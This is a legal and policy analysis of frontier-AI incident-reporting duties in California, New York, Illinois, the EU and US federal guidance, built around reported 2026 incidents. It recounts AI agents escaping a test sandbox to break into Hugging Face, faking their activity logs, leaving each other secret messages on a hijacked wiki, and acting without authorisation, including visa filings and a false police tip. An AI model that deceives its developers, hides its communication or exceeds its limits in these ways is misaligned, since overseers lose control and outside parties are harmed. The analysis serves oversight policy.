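Four kinds of event qualify, and three of them have outcome thresholds.

| Trigger | Harm required | Would an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently mass casualties or very large property damage | No |
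| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Yes, if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

The second and fourth triggers depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

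- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

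Stealing a model's weights is therefore not reportable by itself, so the engineer in the earlier example would not have caused a reportable incident, however valuable the model was. Suppose the company confirmed the theft on 10 April, and the following February a gang used the copy to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result. The theft would then arguably have "resulted in" a death. To report it, the company would still have to find out that the gang had used its model, and the hospital probably couldn't tell it that.

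The act's whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. This wider definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not expand the company's duty to report. It is unclear whether copying weights causes a loss of property when the developer still has the original.

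The two triggers for reporting a loss of control leave an odd gap. If an agent escapes its developer's control and injures one person, the developer must report the incident. If the agent instead shuts down a port's computers and causes $900 million in losses without injuring anyone, neither the loss-of-control trigger nor the catastrophic-risk trigger applies.

The duty is less likely to cover misuse. A cyberattack falls under the second item of the list only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in the earlier example of the clinic chain, the criminals directed the model themselves. An attack they supervised might not qualify, however much damage it did, unless the model also evaded somebody's control or helped with one of the listed weapons. The developer might therefore not have to report the attack to the state, even if it knew exactly what its customers had done.

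### The two deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. For stolen weights, the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident that meets the whole definition, including the death or injury, not when it discovers the theft alone.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This may be a police force or another public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be the Office of Emergency Services. This makes sense because the Office collects reports and may not be best placed to stop, for example, an attack on a hospital.

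But the 24-hour rule applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Under the weights and loss-of-control triggers, someone must already have been injured or killed. Only deception, or property damage on a catastrophic scale, could lead to a 24-hour notice before anyone was hurt. If a developer discovered its agent inside a hospital's network before any patient was hurt, SB 53 might not require it to tell anyone that day, although another law could.

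The report must give the date of the incident, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The act allows but does not require a developer to file an amended report if it learns more later, so the developer can send a first account before its investigation is complete.

### Who can read the reports

SB 53 creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

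The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt only from California's records law, so the exemption would not by itself bind a federal agency that received a copy. It may also not cover a 24-hour notice sent directly to a police force, because it refers to reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, though other exemptions might apply.

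The act has no safe harbour, so it does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the developer that sent it. The attorney general can read the reports and is the only official who can seek the penalties. A developer's lawyers would probably advise caution in reporting a failure to follow the company's own framework. Wei and Heim's argument for separating learning from enforcement applies here.

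Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are also exempt from public-records requests, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The act does not require the summaries to list individual incidents. A summary could in principle have warned the state before July 2026 that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI, but it is unlikely to have mentioned the early warnings, because OpenAI's incident-response leaders had not grasped their significance.

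From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to remove a great deal to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

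There appears to be no published count of the reports California has received so far, and the portal page doesn't give one. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no incident met the threshold or that developers were not complying.

Employees are a second source of information. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the sender every month. Covered employees' reports under these rules are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general must publish a separate anonymised summary of them each year. The law might therefore protect a colleague of the engineer who reported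 the stolen weights, even though the company did not have to report them. She would need to reasonably believe that the theft created such a danger or revealed a violation.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each trigger

OpenAI almost certainly qualifies as a large frontier developer, and the state based its public explanation on the reporting threshold, not on whether the law covers the company.

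The weights trigger did not apply. The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, but no account of the attack describes anyone gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The trigger also requires death or injury, and none is known to have resulted from the attack.

The loss-of-control trigger fits the event much better because the agents had escaped their operator's limits and attacked a third party, but it also requires death or bodily injury.

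The argument that the break-in qualifies is slightly stronger under the catastrophic risk provision. The act lists both cyberattacks that agents carry out without human direction and evasion of the developer's control. If "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" covered any harm from conduct that could have led to a catastrophe, the break-in might qualify. But the phrase more naturally means that the catastrophe has to happen, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The known consequences for Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds.

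The break-in had a realistic chance of qualifying only under the deception trigger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported in September 2026 that METR's investigation had found agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against whoever relies on it. The messages are weaker evidence of deception, because agents can use an unauthorised message board to share work without trying to mislead anyone.

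The law excludes evaluations only from the deception trigger, and only when they were "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. It could argue that a test of hacking naturally encourages concealment, but that isn't quite the same as designing the test to find out whether a model will deceive its developer. Internal use isn't a general exception either, since the form includes a specific question about it.

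The harder requirement is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents had taken part in an attack on a real company's production systems, which is some evidence that a later group of agents could do far more damage. But the reported harm was limited, and the agents seemed to be seeking information about their test. The act does not define "materially", and the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. On the published facts, OpenAI had a reasonable case for reporting but could also have decided in good faith that the trigger did not apply.

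If the trigger did apply, it is unclear when the 15 days began. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, which would put the deadline on 4 August. If it learned of the falsified logs only later, the deadline would also be later. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so a report filed on 4 August would have reached the state two weeks after the announcement. The report could still have been useful if it contained details the announcement left out.

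### The state's explanation and the replies

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The outlet does not report how the office assessed the deception trigger. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have had the best evidence about deception. But the office did not change its position in a later statement to Mission Local, in which a spokesperson said SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...".

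That is a fair description of the act and a sensible limit for ordinary intrusions. If a thief steals payroll records from an AI company, an office concerned with catastrophic AI risk has little to learn from the theft. The Hugging Face case was different because the company's models carried out the attack.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, made a broader criticism at the same hearing. She said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the act's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state has few opportunities to check compliance when almost nothing meets the reporting threshold.

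State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, and that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a bill that would have an effect and that the governor would sign. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the break-in because several of its provisions could have led to a report. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a requirement to do more to prevent such incidents.

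These claims are about what might have happened under a law that never took effect, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made his. Even if he is right about coverage, a report after the break-in would have come too late to protect Hugging Face under either bill, though an audit that exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring might have helped.

The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not address the problem that Hugging Face exposed.

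OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes the case more generally. Kara points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

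Other US disclosure rules would not reliably have covered this gap. According to a September explainer from CNA, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states also have laws on breaches of certain personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may not have to disclose it under either kind of rule, particularly if the company has no public shareholders and the agents took only code or test data.

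### California's trigger after the 2026 laws

Newsom signed dozens of bills on AI and its effects in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI auditors, and neither appears to have changed what developers must report. SB 813 adds a chapter to the Government Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), while SB 53's reporting triggers are in the Business and Professions Code. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out AI audits but don't require developers to get one. The ban on unregistered auditors doesn't start until 2029.

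The governor's actions also suggest that the trigger was unchanged. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, commissioned recommendations on extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently reported. The governor would have had little reason to request this if the definition already covered such incidents. The panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, included wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters. These recommendations were proposals for legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

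In the same week, the attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. He can investigate an attack and sue over it whether or not SB 53 required a report, but by then the state is reviewing a past incident instead of receiving an early warning.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for incident reports, which CSIS gives as 72 hours without making clear whether that figure describes the original act or the amended one. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, both after OpenAI's public announcement.

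The deadline matters only for incidents that meet the reporting threshold. In the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, "critical harm" meant 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. A reportable safety incident could also be one of several specified lesser events, such as a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore have been reportable under that version, depending on how OpenAI judged the risk. CSIS also lists RAISE as an exception to the general pattern of protecting whistleblowers, so New York may rely more than California on companies to report their own incidents.

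Illinois' SB 315 resembles California's framework, but its triggers, deadlines and confidentiality rules may differ. A developer therefore could not safely assume that an incident exempt from reporting in California was also exempt in Illinois.

On 4 September, Wiener and legislators from the other two states, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on AI companies to establish an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Bores had written New York's first AI safety bill. The appeal suggests that even these legislators did not expect existing state laws to be enough.

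## The European Union's serious-incident reports

California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI notified EU authorities about it, according to GovAI. The EU has a lower threshold for cyberattacks than California and a shorter deadline for reporting them. However, an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and it is doubtful whether the EU rules cover unreleased models.

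Article 55 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, creates the duty to report. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's cut-off. The act covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

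These providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The break-in took place about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the duty.

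The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Four harms and four deadlines

Article 3 of the act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

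- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is an outcome threshold, but it is much lower than California's catastrophic-risk trigger. One death is enough, and there is no billion-dollar minimum for property damage. The third outcome doesn't require physical harm. If an agent read patients' records in a European health service, the provider might have to report it because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

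The act does not define "without undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets deadlines for each type of harm. Signing the Code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on incidents.

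| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Does Article 3 list this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

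A provider gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. One possible reason is that a quick warning can limit the damage if an intruder is still active, whereas it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, it would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, rather than on 11 July, when the attack began, or 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it. A five-day deadline would then have expired on 25 July, ten days before a California deadline also counted from 20 July. The Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define the phrase.

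A provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof. In the earlier example of the engineer who copied a model's weights, the alarm went off on 20 March and an investigator confirmed the theft on 10 April. If the alarm alone justified a reasonable suspicion, the report was due on 25 March. Otherwise, it was due on 15 April.

### Whether a theft of weights is a serious incident

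The Code's definition of copying weights covers access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The engineer's theft therefore qualifies even if nobody runs the copy, unlike under California's definition.

But the five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3, and the Code's glossary gives Article 3 priority where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a theft of weights becomes a serious incident only when it causes one of the four harms in the act. The counterargument is that signatories agreed to a specific deadline for such thefts, which would be nearly pointless if it applied only after a death or serious damage. The second argument seems stronger for companies that have signed the Code. For other companies, the theft might count only if losing control of the weights is itself "serious harm to property".

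The law firm Latham & Watkins noticed a similar uncertainty soon after the Code came out. Its *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, which gives providers some leeway.

### Updates and the final report

A provider's first report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model's role, and what the provider has done or recommends. The provider states which of these details it does not have. The root-cause analysis can come later, so the provider does not have to finish its investigation within five days.

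The provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks.

If OpenAI had filed a first report on 25 July, it could have omitted the four accounts on other services, which OpenAI disclosed three days later. The next report would have been due by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its technical report. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider may describe them together if it meets the deadline for the first one.

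### How far "directly or indirectly" reaches

The word "indirectly" brings many cases of misuse within the EU's rules. In the example of the clinics, the model's output helped the criminals enter the victims' systems, though the model never entered them itself. Unlike California's rule, the EU wording applies whether or not a person supervised the attack, so the provider would have to report a serious breach of this kind within five days of learning of its model's role.

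The wording also does not limit the number of steps between the model and the harm. For example, an agent might copy a password during a test and leave it on an outside server, where a thief finds it and uses it months later to shut down a water company. The agent's action arguably led to the shutdown indirectly, but no deadline would begin before the provider learned of the connection.

The Code requires providers to look for incidents themselves by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. Those channels would help a victim who suspected that a model was involved, but the clinics had no way to know whether one was.

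Even under a broad test of causation, an incident must still lead to serious harm. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came directly from a model, but a wasted police inquiry probably wouldn't count as serious harm. The visa applications would be equally hard to fit into any of the four deadlines.

### The long route for a near miss

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. It does not require providers to report near misses separately. If an agent tries and fails to enter a university's server, the AI Office will probably learn of the attempt only if the provider decides that it changes the provider's assessment of its models.

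Before releasing a model, a provider must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. If a near miss gives the provider reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". The provider must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally.

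Near misses by a similar model count too, so an incident with an unreleased model could lead to an update about one already on the market. Near misses can also lead a provider to revise its safety framework, which sets out how it manages these risks. The provider must send any new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

This route is too slow for an urgent warning. The events behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, could have counted as a near miss. But under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the model tests in a full risk assessment. Even if OpenAI had started one immediately, the AI Office would probably have received the update after the attack on Hugging Face.

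Near misses can also appear in the report on a serious incident, but only after that incident has happened. The report must include any related patterns that the provider found while monitoring its released models.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of California and the EU by Gomez and colleagues, who identified two further gaps. Neither regime has a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, or to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible. The first gap matters for control incidents, since twenty minor breaches by agents from the same family of models may be more informative than a single serious breach.

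### Confidentiality and fault

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets, source code and information that affects public security or an investigation. The Code applies these rules to everything its signatories send to the AI Office under the safety chapter.

Article 78 still allows the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore tell a national cybersecurity agency that agents had entered a hospital network in its country. It may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. But Article 78 does not oblige the Commission to send each report to all 27 member states.

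The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission takes the same position. The law firm compares this with EU data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

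This is much weaker than a safe harbour. Even if a report is not a confession, it can contain evidence that the company broke the law, and the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, so a provider has reason to worry about both candid and evasive reports. GovAI recommends trying safe-harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reporting.

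### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. These systems include software that screens job applicants and safety components in medical devices. Sidhu and colleagues note that the deadlines are 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. Article 73 has no five-day category for cyberattacks. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

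The Commission drafted guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but the draft excludes the duty under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

Sources disagree about whether Article 73 already applies. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) nevertheless lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. When lawmakers had reached only a provisional agreement, the law firm Pinsent Masons included incident reporting among the duties they planned to delay.

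The earlier date is probably formally correct. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, and they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover, so the disagreement may make little practical difference.

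### What OpenAI told the Commission

GovAI cites a Commission video as evidence that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but its summary gives no date for the notice. By 31 July the Commission had said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI*. That contact doesn't show that the Commission had received a formal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. The Commission does not appear to have announced any enforcement step over the break-in.

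It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was unreleased.

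The Code supports a broader reading. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. Under its definition, several versions can also count as one model, so the answer may depend on how closely the research model resembled one OpenAI had already released. But a voluntary code cannot extend the act, and a company facing a fine would rely on Article 2(8). Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents in tests before release. GovAI would make reporting mandatory for incidents during training, testing and internal use.

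OpenAI also filed a report about its agents taking over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months, the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. According to TNW, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

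No reporting deadline clearly applies to the wiki case. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it may not have been a serious incident under Article 3. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS, and promised its own disclosure framework. Its claim was reasonable for harmless misbehaviour, but the company had already signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

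Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission stayed in close contact with OpenAI but announced no enforcement step over the wiki either.

### What happens after a report

Under the Code, providers investigate their own incidents. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, however serious the incident. The Commission may request information and access to models, but it does not have to. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service.

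The AI Office would need enough technical staff to check a provider's explanation. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that urgent deadlines left its staff no time to follow developments in frontier AI. A year later, in the law that postponed the high-risk rules, lawmakers still urged the Commission to give the Office enough money and qualified staff.

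A provider also does not have to share what it learned with other developers. The AI Office could send them a warning without the confidential details, and signatories would then have to consider it when identifying the risks of their own models. But the EU rules do not require the Office to send one.

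## The United States federal reporting channel

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's reporting duty. In October 2026 the White House told AI developers to report incidents anyway, and a week later three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what to report and to whom. Congress has several proposals for a legal duty but has passed none of them.

### The demand of 9 October

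President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to the president and his chief of staff. The task force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

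Days earlier, the leaders of six technology companies had signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews. A company could keep all three promises without telling the government when a safety control failed.

The Force had its first case within a week. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted visa applications, and the next day the Force gave a statement to the news outlet Axios. According to Aydogan's account of the statement, the Force considers disclosing and remedying such incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The Force named no penalties or means of enforcement in the statement.

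Hoefer describes the demand as requiring developers to disclose incidents "immediately", but it is unclear when that obligation begins. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police about the false tip at most eleven days after detection, but up to 83 days after the event.

The next week, the Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic had reported the visa forms itself, and within a day it had become the Force's public example. Other developers may conclude that coming forward would hurt them, but staying silent is also risky because outside researchers have already exposed incidents that companies had not disclosed.

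### Michael's process and the 120 days

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to build a reporting system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

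Two days later, Clayton used the visa forms to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. But the Force had already called reporting an obligation on 9 October. The most likely explanation is that the earlier statement expressed what the White House expected, while Clayton was talking about a requirement the government could enforce.

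The 120-day deadline is for the Force's recommendations to the president on AI oversight. MeriTalk mentions it alongside the Force's founding on 4 October, which would put the deadline on 1 February 2027. Stan counts from the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October, which gives 12 February. Neither account gives a date for Michael's reporting system, so the Force could deliver its advice about reporting within the 120 days before any channel is working.

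Michael does not appear to have published a form, a definition or a deadline by early December. On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the accord, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists only results about the accord's controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also announce a process for controls meant to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls should help companies notice more incidents, the step that failed in the Philadelphia case, but someone still has to decide which ones to report to the government.

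### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices*, the 16 October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, is much more specific than the Force's demand. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said it was thinking particularly of unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. The EU's rules may not cover those models.

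An event is a control incident under the guidance if it meets all of these conditions:

- one or more agents took a significant action;
- neither the operator nor an attacker had directed the agent to take it;
- the action compromised a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit;
- the operator had imposed that limit to define the task or to keep humans in charge.

This is an event threshold, since it does not require anyone to be harmed. Implicit limits count, so an operator cannot exclude an event on the grounds that the limit was unwritten. The operator still has some room to judge what is "significant".

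A control incident is caused by the AI system and, unlike a cybersecurity incident, need not target a computer system or its information. National Law Review lists some of the agencies' examples, including unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical equipment. The false homicide tip easily fits this definition, although it probably would not have been serious enough to meet the EU's reporting threshold.

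A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The alert OpenAI received on 27 June about agents scanning its research network would arguably have qualified, based on what staff knew that day, though it fell far short of the reporting threshold in California's law.

The definition leaves out much of what a developer might want to report. Of the three invented cases at the start, only the agent's entry into the university's server would be a control incident. The theft of model weights would not qualify because an engineer carried it out, and the attacks on clinics would not qualify because criminals were directing the model.

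### Which agency receives what

| What the developer has to tell | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incidents that existing law covers | CISA and law enforcement | Required where a law applies |
| Control incidents and near misses | NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre | Voluntary, after any required report |
| Timelines, transcripts and notice of the compromise | Organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | Voluntary under the guidance |
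| Details for the public | Anyone | Voluntary unless another law applies; "as early as feasible" |

The agencies want affected organisations to be told about an incident even if they were not the agent's final target. In the Hugging Face break-in, those organisations would have included the holders of the four accounts on other services. Notification would not reach everyone with an interest in the case. For example, a hospital that relied on one of those services might learn of the attack only if the service told it.

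Voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, according to National Law Review. This is sensible because a conventional break-in report describes the damage to the victim's computers. NIST might learn from such a report which server an agent entered, but not that the agent was trying to find out how its test was scored.

A single event can belong in several rows of the table. An agent that breaks into a hospital's server causes both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, so the developer might write to CISA, the police, NIST, the NSA and the hospital, as well as the Force. In a bulletin of 2 November, NIST listed incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

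### How the demand and the guidance fit together

The Force wants reports of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, whereas the agencies' new definitions cover only cases where an agent exceeded its limits on its own. The two channels also seem to have different goals. NIST writes standards and does not regulate AI developers, so it is a natural recipient for reports meant for learning. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", which suggests that the Force would collect reports for enforcement.

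Neither text creates a legal duty to report, so refusing to tell the Force about a harmless control incident would probably not, on its own, break federal law. But refusal could still lead to penalties under existing civil and criminal law, which Kupor plans to enforce with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety*. CNA explains that the FTC could act against a company that misrepresents its safety by concealing known weaknesses. A developer that had advertised secure testing might therefore face FTC action for hiding an escape, even though no statute required it to report one.

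Legal experts doubt how far this can go, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The threat is also weakest for the events most useful to a learning channel. An agent that tries and fails to leave its test has harmed nobody, so there may be no violation to prosecute.

The voluntary guidance could have more legal effect than the demand. The agencies state that it is not legal or compliance guidance, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A hospital that sued over an intrusion could then ask why the developer had not followed practices that three federal agencies recommended.

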